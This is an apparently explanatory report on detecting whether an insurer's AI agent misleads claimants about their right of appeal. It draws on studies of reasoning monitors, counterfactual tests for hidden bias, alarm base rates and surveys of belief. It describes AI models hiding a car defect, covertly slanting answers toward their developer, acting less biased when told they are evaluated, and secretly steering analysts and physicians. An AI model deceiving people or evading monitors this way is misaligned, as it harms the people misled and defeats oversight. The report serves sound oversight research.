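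A monitor that searches for emotional pressure can miss the most effective messages. Suppose the agent answers a question about appealing with twelve calm statements about how thoroughly the insurer investigates claims and how seldom it changes a decision, then adds the required notice. A labelling model that looks for fear, guilt and urgency would find nothing to flag in this letter. If some of the statements are false, checking them against the records can catch them, and the insurer could use that check to limit the agent to accurate statements. But if all twelve are true, the letter passes that check as well.

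Counting claims would not solve this either, because a good explanation of a refusal also contains many facts. The monitor would have to consider which side the facts support and whether the agent left out equally relevant facts supporting the other. This is the problem of omissions again, but this time there is no short list of required facts to check against.

These results may not apply to the insurer's agent. The models in both studies were instructed to persuade, while the insurer's agent is instructed to explain. The political study also used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may persuade differently.

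### Comparing the agent's reasoning with its messages

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the insurer can read this reasoning, it may learn that the agent knew something and chose not to mention it. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of monitor in negotiations between two language models over a used Nissan. The asking price was $12,600, slightly above the guidebook range. Only the seller knew that the transmission was failing and might soon need a $6,000 replacement, and its instructions were to keep this from the buyer.

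A third, much smaller model compared the seller's reasoning with each message. In one case the seller noted in its reasoning that a shudder was "temporarily masked and not documented", but told the buyer that the car ran perfectly. When the monitor detected a contradiction like this, it sent the buyer an alert with an explanation before the buyer's next turn.

The alerts changed what buyers did, but not reliably. When a mid-sized buyer faced a large seller, it walked away from about 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with it. The smallest buyer, facing the same seller, still accepted a deal more than half the time. Prices in the remaining deals tended to be lower, but many were still well above the car's fair value, which is roughly $5,000 to $6,500 after subtracting the repair from the guidebook range. Coffey and colleagues conclude that the monitor's usefulness may depend less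 on its accuracy than on the buyer's negotiating skill. The buyers were models, so this isn't direct evidence about people, but it is a reason to doubt that a warning attached to a misleading letter would protect every claimant.

In another set of trials, the researchers told the seller that a monitor might read its reasoning. Buyers walked away even more often (56% of the time), but the monitor flagged the seller about as often as before (109 times in 100 negotiations, compared with 103).

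The researchers checked 60 of the alerts themselves and judged 50 of them (83.3%) correct. For the smallest seller, which sometimes got confused about its role, only 65% were correct. They did not check the messages that the monitor passed, so the number of deceptions it missed is unknown. The monitor flagged the larger sellers less often, which could mean that they deceived less often or that they did so in ways a small monitor couldn't detect.

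This test was also easy in that the sellers had explicit instructions to hide a specific defect, so the defect was likely to appear in their reasoning. An insurer would not instruct its agent to hide the right of appeal, but if the agent had picked up a tendency to discourage appeals in some other way, that tendency might not appear in its reasoning.

### Swapping one fact

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Leakage* how little a model's reasoning may reveal. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate, but mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if on the other. In one run, any answer below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million,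 then revised its assumptions several times, repeatedly stating that it was giving its honest best estimate, and ended at 36 million.

A close reader of this reasoning might get suspicious, but a monitor that checked whether the reasoning contradicted the answer would find the same assurance of honesty in both. The answer is also defensible, since nobody knows the true number of giraffe spots. The bias becomes clear only when the researchers swap the two causes, keep everything else the same and run the model many times. The estimates then tend to shift to the other side of the threshold.

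Betley and colleagues call this covert value leakage, meaning a model's own values influence its answer against the user's wishes and the model doesn't disclose it. In the giraffe task, the model may instead have been trying to please a user who presumably preferred the good cause. The researchers tested a version in which the estimate only decided whether the user or a friend would choose the charity. Claude models favoured the user there too, but less strongly.

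Their career-advice task is closer to the insurer's case. The user has an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of a duller but better-paid job at another, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. The researchers varied which companies the user named. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which makes a dull job easier to accept. Claude Fable 5 mentioned it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summary of the paper was also slightly more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant, so a user who received one of these answers could not notice the slant. In this task, Fable 5 often mentioned a possible conflict of interest when the offer was Anthropic's, but most other models mentioned one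 in fewer than 1% of their answers.

The insurer can use the same method without involving any claimants. Suppose it takes a set of old files and has the agent write two batches of letters, one in which each claim is for £400 and one in which it is for £40,000. The right of appeal is identical in both. All the letters contain the required notice, but 30% of those about small claims leave out the helpful remark that appealing is free, compared with 54% of those about large claims. Betley and colleagues have a formula for the share of answers that must have been biased to produce such a gap:

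$$\frac{0.54 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} \approx 0.34$$

The formula assumes that a biased letter always omits the remark and that other letters omit it at the normal rate of 30%. Of every 100 letters about large claims, the agent left the remark out of about 34 because of the amount at stake and out of another 20 for other reasons. Nothing in the letters distinguishes these two groups, so the insurer can establish that its agent is biased but not that it treated a particular claimant unfairly.

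With 200 letters in each batch, chance alone will fairly often produce a gap of several percentage points. Reliably detecting a true gap of 4 points would take about 2,000 letters in each batch, which is feasible because the agent can write them overnight and nobody has to send them.

Knowing what to swap is harder. The insurer has to suspect that the amount matters before it can test for that, and the slant might instead depend on the claimant's postcode or on how well they write. The swapped fact must also be one that should make no difference. Betley and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, but some answers treated the question as one about that company's prospects, for which the name could legitimately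 matter.

A clean result can also mislead. In the giraffe task, adding a note that the prompt was an evaluation reduced the bias on average, so the insurer's test files should look exactly like real ones. An agent may also show no gap just because it has no preference about the fact being tested, and it could still be biased about something else. OpenAI's models, for example, showed no favouritism towards OpenAI in the career-advice task, but when users asked them to choose randomly between two leisure activities, they tended to choose the one they had rated more highly.

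Once the insurer has found a slant, it may be able to remove the cause. In another of the experiments, coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of different models. They favoured some names, although one model had written all the answers. Telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed this bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. The insurer could likewise withhold the claim amount from its agent when the agent writes about appeals.

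### How many alarms are right

All the checks on individual messages have to find rare cases among very many ordinary ones. Suppose 40 of the 40,000 conversations in a month seriously mislead the claimant. The monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Conversations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously misleading | 40 | 36 |
| Not seriously misleading | 39,960 | 799 |
| Total | 40,000 | 835 |

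Only 36 of the 835 alarms (4.3%) are correct. The share was 83.3% in the used-car study because the sellers there had orders to conceal the defect, so almost every negotiation contained something to find. If half of the insurer's conversations were misleading, 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms in a test is therefore a poor guide to the share in deployment unless misleading messages are about equally common in both.

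A false alarm rate of 2% is not especially pessimistic. When Akbulut and colleagues had their model simply help simulated people reach a decision, the labelling model still flagged 1.9% of its replies. Some of those flags may have been correct, but a conversation usually contains several replies, and each could trigger a false alarm.

Catching more misleading conversations would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. If the monitor caught all 40, that share would rise from 4.3% to 4.8%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The insurer should therefore put most of its effort into reducing false alarms, for example by relying on exact comparisons with its records wherever it can.

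Even though only 4.3% of the alarms are correct, they are useful for deciding what staff should read. The alarms pick out 835 conversations a month, including 36 of the 40 bad ones, whereas the same number chosen at random would include about one. Reading the flagged conversations takes about 140 hours a month at ten minutes each. But the alarms are a poor basis for accusing the agent, and reviewers who find that 24 out of 25 are false may stop reading carefully.

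They also cover only the worst conversations. In the earlier comparison, the agent left 1,600 more claimants a month mistaken about their right of appeal than the plain notice would have. The 40 seriously misleading conversations can account for at most 40 of them. The rest must have got the wrong idea from letters that a reviewer reading them one at a time would probably have approved.

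## Reading beliefs from replies and later behaviour

Most of the 1,600 additional mistaken claimants received letters that a reviewer would have approved. To find them, the insurer has to look at how claimants reply, what they ask, and whether they later complain, appeal or accept a payment. These signals come from the claimants themselves, and the insurer can get them without running a survey. All figures for the insurer in this section are invented.

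Some replies show what a person believes almost as clearly as a direct answer would. A claimant who writes "so I have until the 30th to appeal" has understood the letter, and one who writes "it's a disgrace that you don't allow appeals" has not. Questions are often harder to interpret. "Is there anything else I can do?" could come from someone who missed the notice, or from someone who read it and hopes for a quicker route. A complaint about a rude assessor doesn't show whether the claimant knows they can appeal. A claimant who accepts half of what they asked for may think the amount is fair, need the money this week, or believe they can never get more.

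### What a reply is worth

The insurer can also use Bayes' rule to weigh an ambiguous reply. It multiplies the odds that the claimant is mistaken by how many times more likely a mistaken claimant is to give that reply than a correctly informed one.

Suppose 10% of claimants wrongly think they cannot appeal, so the odds that a given claimant is mistaken are 1 to 9. A claimant writes "I suppose that's the end of it". Of the mistaken claimants, 30% send a reply like this. So do 5% of those who know they can appeal, because they have decided to drop the matter. The reply is six times as likely from a mistaken claimant, so the odds rise to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%.

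Silence is much weaker evidence. If 70% of mistaken claimants and 60% of the others never reply, silence raises the probability that a claimant is mistaken only from 10% to about 11.5%. The table applies these rates to a month's claimants.

| What the claimant does | Mistaken | Not mistaken | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a resigned reply | 1,200 | 1,800 | 40% |
| Sends nothing | 2,800 | 21,600 | 11.5% |
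| Sends any other reply | 0 | 12,600 | 0% |
| Total | 4,000 | 36,000 | 10% |

The zero is a simplification, since some mistaken claimants would write about something else. Even so, the table shows that the insurer can learn little from replies alone. Mistakes are common among claimants who sent resigned replies, but 70% of the mistaken claimants are among the 24,400 who sent nothing.

A probability of 40% may still be enough to justify sending a reminder about appeals to all 3,000 people who wrote a resigned reply. The reminder would cost little and would hardly bother the 1,800 who didn't need it. But a 40% probability is far too low to conclude that the agent misled a particular person.

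The result also depends heavily on the rates. If 15% of correctly informed claimants wrote resigned replies instead of 5%, such a reply would raise the probability only to 18%. To estimate these rates, the insurer needs a group of claimants whose beliefs it already knows, which in practice means asking some of them. The starting figure of 10% is also uncertain, because it is the share of claimants who are mistaken after a plain notice. After the agent's letters the share is 14%, which would raise the result from 40% to 49%, but the insurer doesn't know that share and is trying to find it out.

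Combining several replies from one person can easily produce false confidence. Two resigned replies multiply the odds by 36 and raise the probability to 80% only if the replies are independent, given what the person believes. Someone who writes gloomily once will probably do so again whatever they believe about appeals, so the second reply adds much less evidence than the first.

The insurer might instead count resigned replies across all claimants. At the rates above, it would receive 3,000 a month if 10% of claimants were mistaken and 3,400 if 14% were. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference of 400. But if the agent starts ending its letters with a friendly invitation to write back, the share of correctly informed claimants who send a resigned reply might rise from 5% to 6%. The insurer would then receive 3,360 resigned replies with no increase in mistaken beliefs, so a change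 in the agent's style can produce almost the same count as a change in what claimants believe.

### Agreement that hides a misunderstanding

A claimant who replies "thanks, understood" may have understood something other than what the insurer meant. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) studies this problem in conversations between colleagues. In its opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch, a machine-learning library, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version that the client still uses, but the engineer spends the week on its modern successor, PyTorch. Nothing in their conversation reveals the misunderstanding, because neither has noticed it.

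The researchers studied 18 real meetings with 43 participants to find out how common this is. A model read each transcript and wrote multiple-choice questions about what the group had agreed, which the participants answered separately. Their answers revealed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed they had not voiced.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models can find such disagreements just by reading. They generated conversations with hidden disagreements planted in them, so they knew the right answers. When they asked GPT-5.4 to list the disagreements in a transcript, about 30% of its list was correct and it found 36% of the planted ones. When it wrote questions for simulated participants to answer, these figures rose to 45% and 58%. The test is deliberately hard, because the instructions for generating the conversations forbade any open debate of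 the planted disagreements. Real conversations may contain more clues, but a claimant's two-line reply contains far fewer than a meeting.

People in a negotiation often have reason to hide what they think, while colleagues in a meeting usually don't. *BEDA* (2025) illustrates this with a dialogue from a game between a keeper and a burglar, in which software estimates what the burglar believes. The estimate improves as the dialogue continues, and by the second round it includes an event that the burglar had only implied. The keeper then uses the estimate to give a deliberately vague answer. Longer conversations can therefore reveal more about beliefs, but a player with opposed interests can respond by revealing less.

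Suppose the insurer's agent may also offer partial settlements. A claimant who thinks there is no appeal is in a weak bargaining position and has good reason to hide it, perhaps by writing "improve your offer or I'll take this further". If mistaken and well-informed claimants are equally likely to write this, the probability that the claimant is mistaken stays at 10%. A monitor that took the threat literally would wrongly count a bluffing claimant as someone who knows their rights. Claimants might also learn to sound more resigned than they are if the insurer phoned everyone who sounded resigned and sometimes raised its offer.

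### Signs of belief in 1.5 million conversations

In the largest search for such signs so far, published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. If it rated any of these as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that a distortion had occurred. Models also summarised groups of similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading what individual users wrote.

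According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for distortion was more common for beliefs (about 1 in 1,300 conversations) than for value judgments (1 in 2,100) or actions (1 in 6,000). Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and occurred in less than 1% of those about software development. Claude seldom distorted beliefs by inventing facts and more often did so by enthusiastically confirming users' suspicions, for example that a partner was manipulative or that neighbours were spying on them. A monitor that compared messages with a database would miss most of these cases, because the database would not include private matters such as a partner's motives.

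The researchers compared the model's ratings with those of one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of the 350 cases and were within one level of each other in 96%. Agreement within one level is easy to reach on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would achieve it in every case the person didn't rate "severe". The 74% is more informative, but it comes from a small sample and one person's judgment.

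Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed afterwards. It may show that Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory, for example, but the user may not have believed Claude. Anthropic writes that it "cannot directly confirm harm" for this reason. The ratings are therefore closer to a measure of what happened in the conversation than of its effect on the user.

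The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in about 720 conversations. Users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some appeared to have ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or sent confrontational messages because of what they now believed. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. This is stronger evidence than a rating of a conversation's potential to distort beliefs, since it includes users' own words and actions. But the researchers had only a handful of clear examples for checking this part of the method. Many users also seem to have had their suspicions before the conversation, and the transcripts can't show how far those would have grown without Claude.

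User ratings would not have exposed the problem. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Conversations with signs of distorted actions received a smaller share than average, probably because these signs often included regret. But ratings were again above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, which makes sense because people who don't know they are mistaken have no reason to complain. Similarly, the insurer might get excellent satisfaction scores from claimants who came away from a kind letter thinking that nothing more could be done.

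The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, whether different people were leaving ratings, or whether users had become more willing to discuss personal problems. The insurer would have the same difficulty explaining a rise in resigned replies after a storm brought in thousands of new claimants.

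All of this evidence concerns users, who are in the conversation and often describe their beliefs at length. A third party may leave no such record. Some users in the study sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. The transcripts don't show what the recipients came to believe about the sender. The recipients couldn't rate the conversation, correct a false statement in it or mention what they had believed before.

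The insurer's claimants can write back to the agent, but most don't, and those who do write far less than someone who confides in a chatbot every evening. Other people are outside the conversation. If a claimant's daughter reads the letter aloud to him and tells him there is no point in appealing, the insurer has no record of her.

### Belief changes that leave the decision the same

A monitor with a complete record of people's decisions would still miss many changes in belief. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, the 2025 study that recommends recording the type of change as well as its size, shows this with 304 US participants. Each participant judged 24 factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, which they could not leave at 50, then read a short AI response and set the slider again. The AI was always right on factual claims and was equally likely to support or oppose the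 participant's view on opinions.

| Change after the AI's response | Share of judgments | Did the person change sides? |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped to the AI's side | 21.0% | Yes |
| Strengthened: already agreed with the AI and became more certain | 28.7% | No |
| Weakened: still disagreed with the AI, but less firmly | 9.0% | No |
| Unchanged | 22.1% | No |
| Moved away from the AI's side | 19.3% | Sometimes |

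A monitor that recorded only which side people ended on would detect the flips but miss the strengthened and weakened beliefs, which together made up nearly two thirds of all changes towards the AI's side.

A monitor that recorded only people's decisions could also miss the effect of the agent's tone. Highly confident responses moved beliefs further towards the AI's side than hesitant ones did (13.2 points on average, compared with 10.6), but did not make people significantly more likely to change sides.

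Some of the smaller changes were probably noise, but the study can't show how much, because no group set the slider twice without reading anything in between. Participants also misidentified which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of cases, even though the responses were short and they had just read them. This accounts for some of the movement away from the AI. Similarly, claimants who received a letter may not have understood it.

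Suppose one of the insurer's claimants believes with probability 0.6 that she cannot appeal, and a discouraging letter raises this to 0.95. She would not have appealed before and does not appeal now, so her file looks the same, but a later reminder is less likely to change her mind. Another claimant's probability for the same belief rises from 0.05 to 0.45. He still appeals, but one more discouraging letter might stop him. The insurer's individual constraint would miss both cases because it applies only when a letter pushes someone's probability past one half.

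### What a fall in appeals can mean

The number of appeals is the insurer's most reliable behavioural record. If a share *m* of claimants wrongly think they cannot appeal and therefore never do, and a share *a* of the others appeal, then

$$\text{appeal rate} = (1 - m) \times a$$

Suppose that after a plain notice 10% of claimants are mistaken and 12% of all claimants, or 4,800 people a month, appeal. Then *a* is 13.3%. If the agent raises the mistaken share to 14% and nothing else changes, it misleads 1,600 more people, but appeals fall by only 213, to about 4,587, because most of those people would not have appealed anyway. A large effect on beliefs can therefore change behaviour only slightly.

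The same fall would occur if no additional claimants were mistaken and *a* dropped slightly, from 13.3% to 12.7%. That could happen for good reasons, such as fairer settlements or clearer explanations that persuade people the refusal was correct, or because claimants are short of time, as in a holiday month. The insurer knows the appeal rate but not *m* or *a*, so it can't determine the cause from the number of appeals alone.

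The outcomes of the remaining appeals can help. Suppose 40% of appeals normally succeed, and that mistaken beliefs and lack of time are as likely to prevent a strong appeal as a weak one.

| Why 213 appeals are missing | Share of remaining appeals that succeed |
|---|---|
| More claimants think they cannot appeal | 40% |
| Claimants are short of time | 40% |
| Clear explanations persuade people with hopeless cases to give up | 42% |
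| Fair settlements satisfy people with strong cases | 37% |

A change in the success rate would give the insurer some evidence for an innocent explanation. If the rate stays at 40%, the insurer still can't tell whether claimants hold false beliefs or are just busy. Several explanations may also be true at once. For example, clearer letters and fair settlements could together leave the rate close to 40% without anyone being mistaken. Late appeals with a note such as "nobody told me I could do this" would be more informative, but by then the claimant may already have lost the money.

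A steady number of appeals does not prove that the agent is safe either. Suppose the agent misleads 1,600 more people but also sends a helpful checklist that raises *a* from 13.3% to 14%. The insurer would receive about 4,816 appeals, slightly more than before, and might conclude that its claimants were better informed.

### Acting without a change of mind

This example assumes that an agent can change what people do separately from what they believe. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it can. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, while a control group talked with a model about a neutral topic. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address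 and submitted the petition, so the measure was more realistic than the one in Google DeepMind's manipulation study, which used fictitious causes.

Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. When participants in the first experiment could switch a donation from the organisation behind the petition to another charity, these conversations made them 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the organisation. The effect was weaker when the action took more effort. Participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation, and those who had talked with a persuasive model made only 2.3 more clicks on average. This difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

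Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how much they supported each petition before and after the conversation. How much an approach increased support barely predicted how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

These correlations are based on only eight strategies. With so few, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

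Other results add to the evidence that changing attitudes and getting signatures are separate effects. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A strategy that could combine all the others raised signatures by 23.7 points. Conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition but increased signing mainly among those who already had, so many people who signed may have needed encouragement more than arguments.

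These effects may differ in size for appeals. Participants were paid to take part and could sign the petition within minutes of the conversation, whereas an appeal may require documents and several letters. Support for a petition is also an attitude, which may behave differently from a factual belief such as "I cannot appeal".

The distinction still matters for the insurer. One of the more effective strategies helped people make a concrete plan for when, where and how to act, and raised signing by 21.2 points. An agent that helped claimants plan their appeals could increase appeals among people who already knew their rights, while doing nothing for those who didn't. An agent could also reduce appeals without misinforming anyone, for example by making the procedure sound exhausting. That could be a serious problem, but it would not break a rule about whether claimants know they can appeal.

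### Recording the beliefs of software

Because beliefs are hard to infer, one option is to design systems that record them explicitly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose this for software agents in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. They define a belief as a commitment that an agent stores and updates based on evidence, and that guides its actions. They don't claim that language models believe things as people do.

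One system stores an agent's beliefs as a network. Each entry records a belief's strength, uncertainty, supporting evidence, source reliability and vulnerability to manipulation. When a message arrives, a language model proposes changes to the network. A component called the Cognitive Firewall blocks a change if it is large, has little supporting evidence and mainly exploits a vulnerability. An auditor could later look up when the agent changed a belief and why.

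The first tests are promising for software, but none measured what a person believed. In 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, a second model judged 68% of a model's responses unsafe without the system and 8% with it. The system wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 simulated attacks on agents that use tools, the rate at which agents chose the attacker's tool fell from 6.5% to zero.

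Li and colleagues are also concerned about changes in people's beliefs. In one of their examples, a user is worried about a risky investment, and an assistant tells them that visionary leaders see such risk as necessary for success. The paper points out that existing systems record the assistant's words but cannot trace the user's change of belief to particular evidence. Li and colleagues' own system doesn't close this gap, because it can inspect and block only changes proposed to the software's network, and a user who is flattered by the argument can change their mind without proposing an update.

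The design lets an agent keep a hypothetical network for another party and predict how that party will react to a message. The insurer's agent might record a probability of 0.9 that a claimant knows she can appeal, with the delivery receipt for her letter as the only evidence. This record would help an auditor see how weak the basis for the 0.9 was. If the agent had recorded that she was probably mistaken and then sent nothing, the insurer would also have evidence of a serious failure. But the 0.9 is the agent's guess, and she might never have opened the letter.

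The same predictions could make an agent more manipulative. Li and colleagues describe an agent that simulates the other party's reactions and then chooses the message that brings their predicted beliefs closest to its own goal. If the insurer rewarded its agent for closing files, the agent could use this to find the wording most likely to make a claimant give up.

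## Asking people what they believe

The most direct way for the insurer to find out whether a claimant knows she can appeal is to ask her. A survey can also reach people who never write back to the agent. But the results depend heavily on the questions, and most people may not answer them. All figures for the insurer in this section are invented.

### A survey for the insurer

Each month the insurer randomly draws 2,000 names from the full list of 40,000 refusals, leaving out only people who haven't consented to surveys. It shouldn't draw only from claimants who replied to the agent, because most mistaken claimants don't reply. If it wants a reliable figure for a small group, such as people who received their letter in translation, it can draw extra names from that group and give each less weight in the overall result.

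An outside research firm should ask the questions, because a claimant may see a survey from the insurer as part of their dispute and answer as they would in a negotiation. For the same reason, the firm promises not to pass individual answers to the claims staff. The agent should have no part in the survey, because if it knew who was in the sample, it could write clearer letters to those people alone.

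The firm contacts everyone 14 days after the refusal, the day named in the insurer's group constraint, when most people will have opened the letter. Because part of a persuasive effect can fade within a month, the firm could also question a separate random sample on day 45. It asks four questions:

1. If you disagreed with this decision, what could you do next?
2. Can this decision be appealed? (Yes, no, don't know)
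3. How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that you could still appeal today?
4. What is the last day for an appeal, or where would you look it up?

The open question comes first because the others mention appeals, which would give the answer away. For the same reason, the firm shows one question at a time and doesn't let people go back. Answers to the third question provide the probability needed to calculate a belief effect. At the end, the firm sends every participant the plain notice of the right of appeal, which corrects the mistaken claimants without identifying them to the insurer.

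The insurer can check a claimant's answer to "Can this decision be appealed?" against its records. It might prefer to ask common questions such as "Did the agent affect your view?" or "Were you satisfied with the explanation?", but the claimant can't know what she would have thought after the plain notice, so she can't reliably answer the first. Her satisfaction score can be high even if the letter misled her, as with the thumbs-up ratings of Claude conversations.

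### Asking about influence

A trial Anthropic published in October 2026 shows how little people's accounts of their decisions can reveal about an agent's influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference (working out causes from data) to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour and then recommended either expanding or ending the programme.

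They first had to make four analytical decisions on which competent people could disagree. For example, they could measure productivity by yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each of these decisions and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

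The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time. They went against it in 14 of every 100 decisions, so they would probably have made about 14 of the 86 matching choices anyway. The coin flip that picked the agent's option therefore determined the analysts' choice in about 72 of every 100 decisions. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

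The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six analysts guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected a coin flip.

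The 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks, because someone defending a statistical method normally gives reasons for it and doesn't name the colleague who suggested it. The 52% bears more directly on influence, but an analyst who had thought an argument through could fairly call the conclusion her own. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

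KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, lists further limits. The agent was instructed to take a side, and the trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 analysts had started.

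An agent that isn't assigned a leaning may still have one. In a check without assigned leanings, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that neither research experience nor the analysts' level of trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence on them. It also reports that 6% of the analyses made with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those made without AI, so the analysts had good reason to value the agent even though it was steering them.

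Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked about influence more directly in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about contested issues, such as the death penalty, while an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The attitudes they later expressed had moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that a control group did not shift in this way. Yet most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or explaining it straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

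Some of those who denied any influence may have been right, since an average shift doesn't mean that everyone moved. The insurer therefore can't assume that a claimant who says "no" was influenced without knowing it, but the "no" is also very weak evidence that the claimant wasn't influenced.

Waiting for people to report something odd works no better, even with experts. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians made decisions about anonymised cases with an AI that secretly steered them towards harmful options, and others with the same AI steering them towards correct ones. The physicians chose the harmful option at 49% of the targeted decision points in the harmful condition and at 2% in the other. In the harmful condition, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported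 nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

### Asking about satisfaction

Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested whether people would notice that an AI advisor was working against them (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025; final version in *PNAS*, September 2026). The 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions that were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. In the financial scenarios, the worse options included a product that didn't exist. Participants rated the options, talked with an advisor for at least ten turns and rated them again.

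All the advisors ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral one tried to help. Another had a hidden objective. It earned 100 points for steering the participant to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the good one. A third had the same objective and a list of psychological manipulation tactics.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarises the final version, the hidden objective raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly 5 to 8 times. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones, and adding the tactics did not reliably increase it. The table combines the final helpfulness ratings with the preprint's figures for participants who mentioned unprompted that the advisor might have ulterior motives.

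| Scenarios | Advisor | Called it helpful | Mentioned ulterior motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden objective | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 87.2% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden objective | 86.5% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden objective and tactics | 75.6% | 9.7% |

In the financial scenarios, fewer people called the misaligned advisors helpful, so the ratings carried some information. But a company that saw only the 86.8% would probably be pleased. In the emotional scenarios, the neutral advisor and the one with only a hidden objective got almost the same ratings, yet participants switched to a worse option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden objective and 12.8% with the neutral advisor.

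Each group had only about 39 people, so one person's answer changes a percentage by about 2.5 points. The experiment also measured stated preferences in imaginary situations, and participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. Still, the unprompted comments suggest that the insurer should add a comment box to its survey. The box would miss most cases, since over two thirds of users' comments expressed no suspicion even about the advisor that drew the most.

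Satisfaction can also mislead when agents negotiate for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, volunteers let Claude agents buy and sell goods for them. Some agents ran on Opus and others on Haiku, a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that Haiku users got worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals about the same as Opus users did (4.06 and 4.05). They could not see what a stronger agent would have got for them. Of 28 people who had used both models in different runs, 11 preferred the Haiku run.

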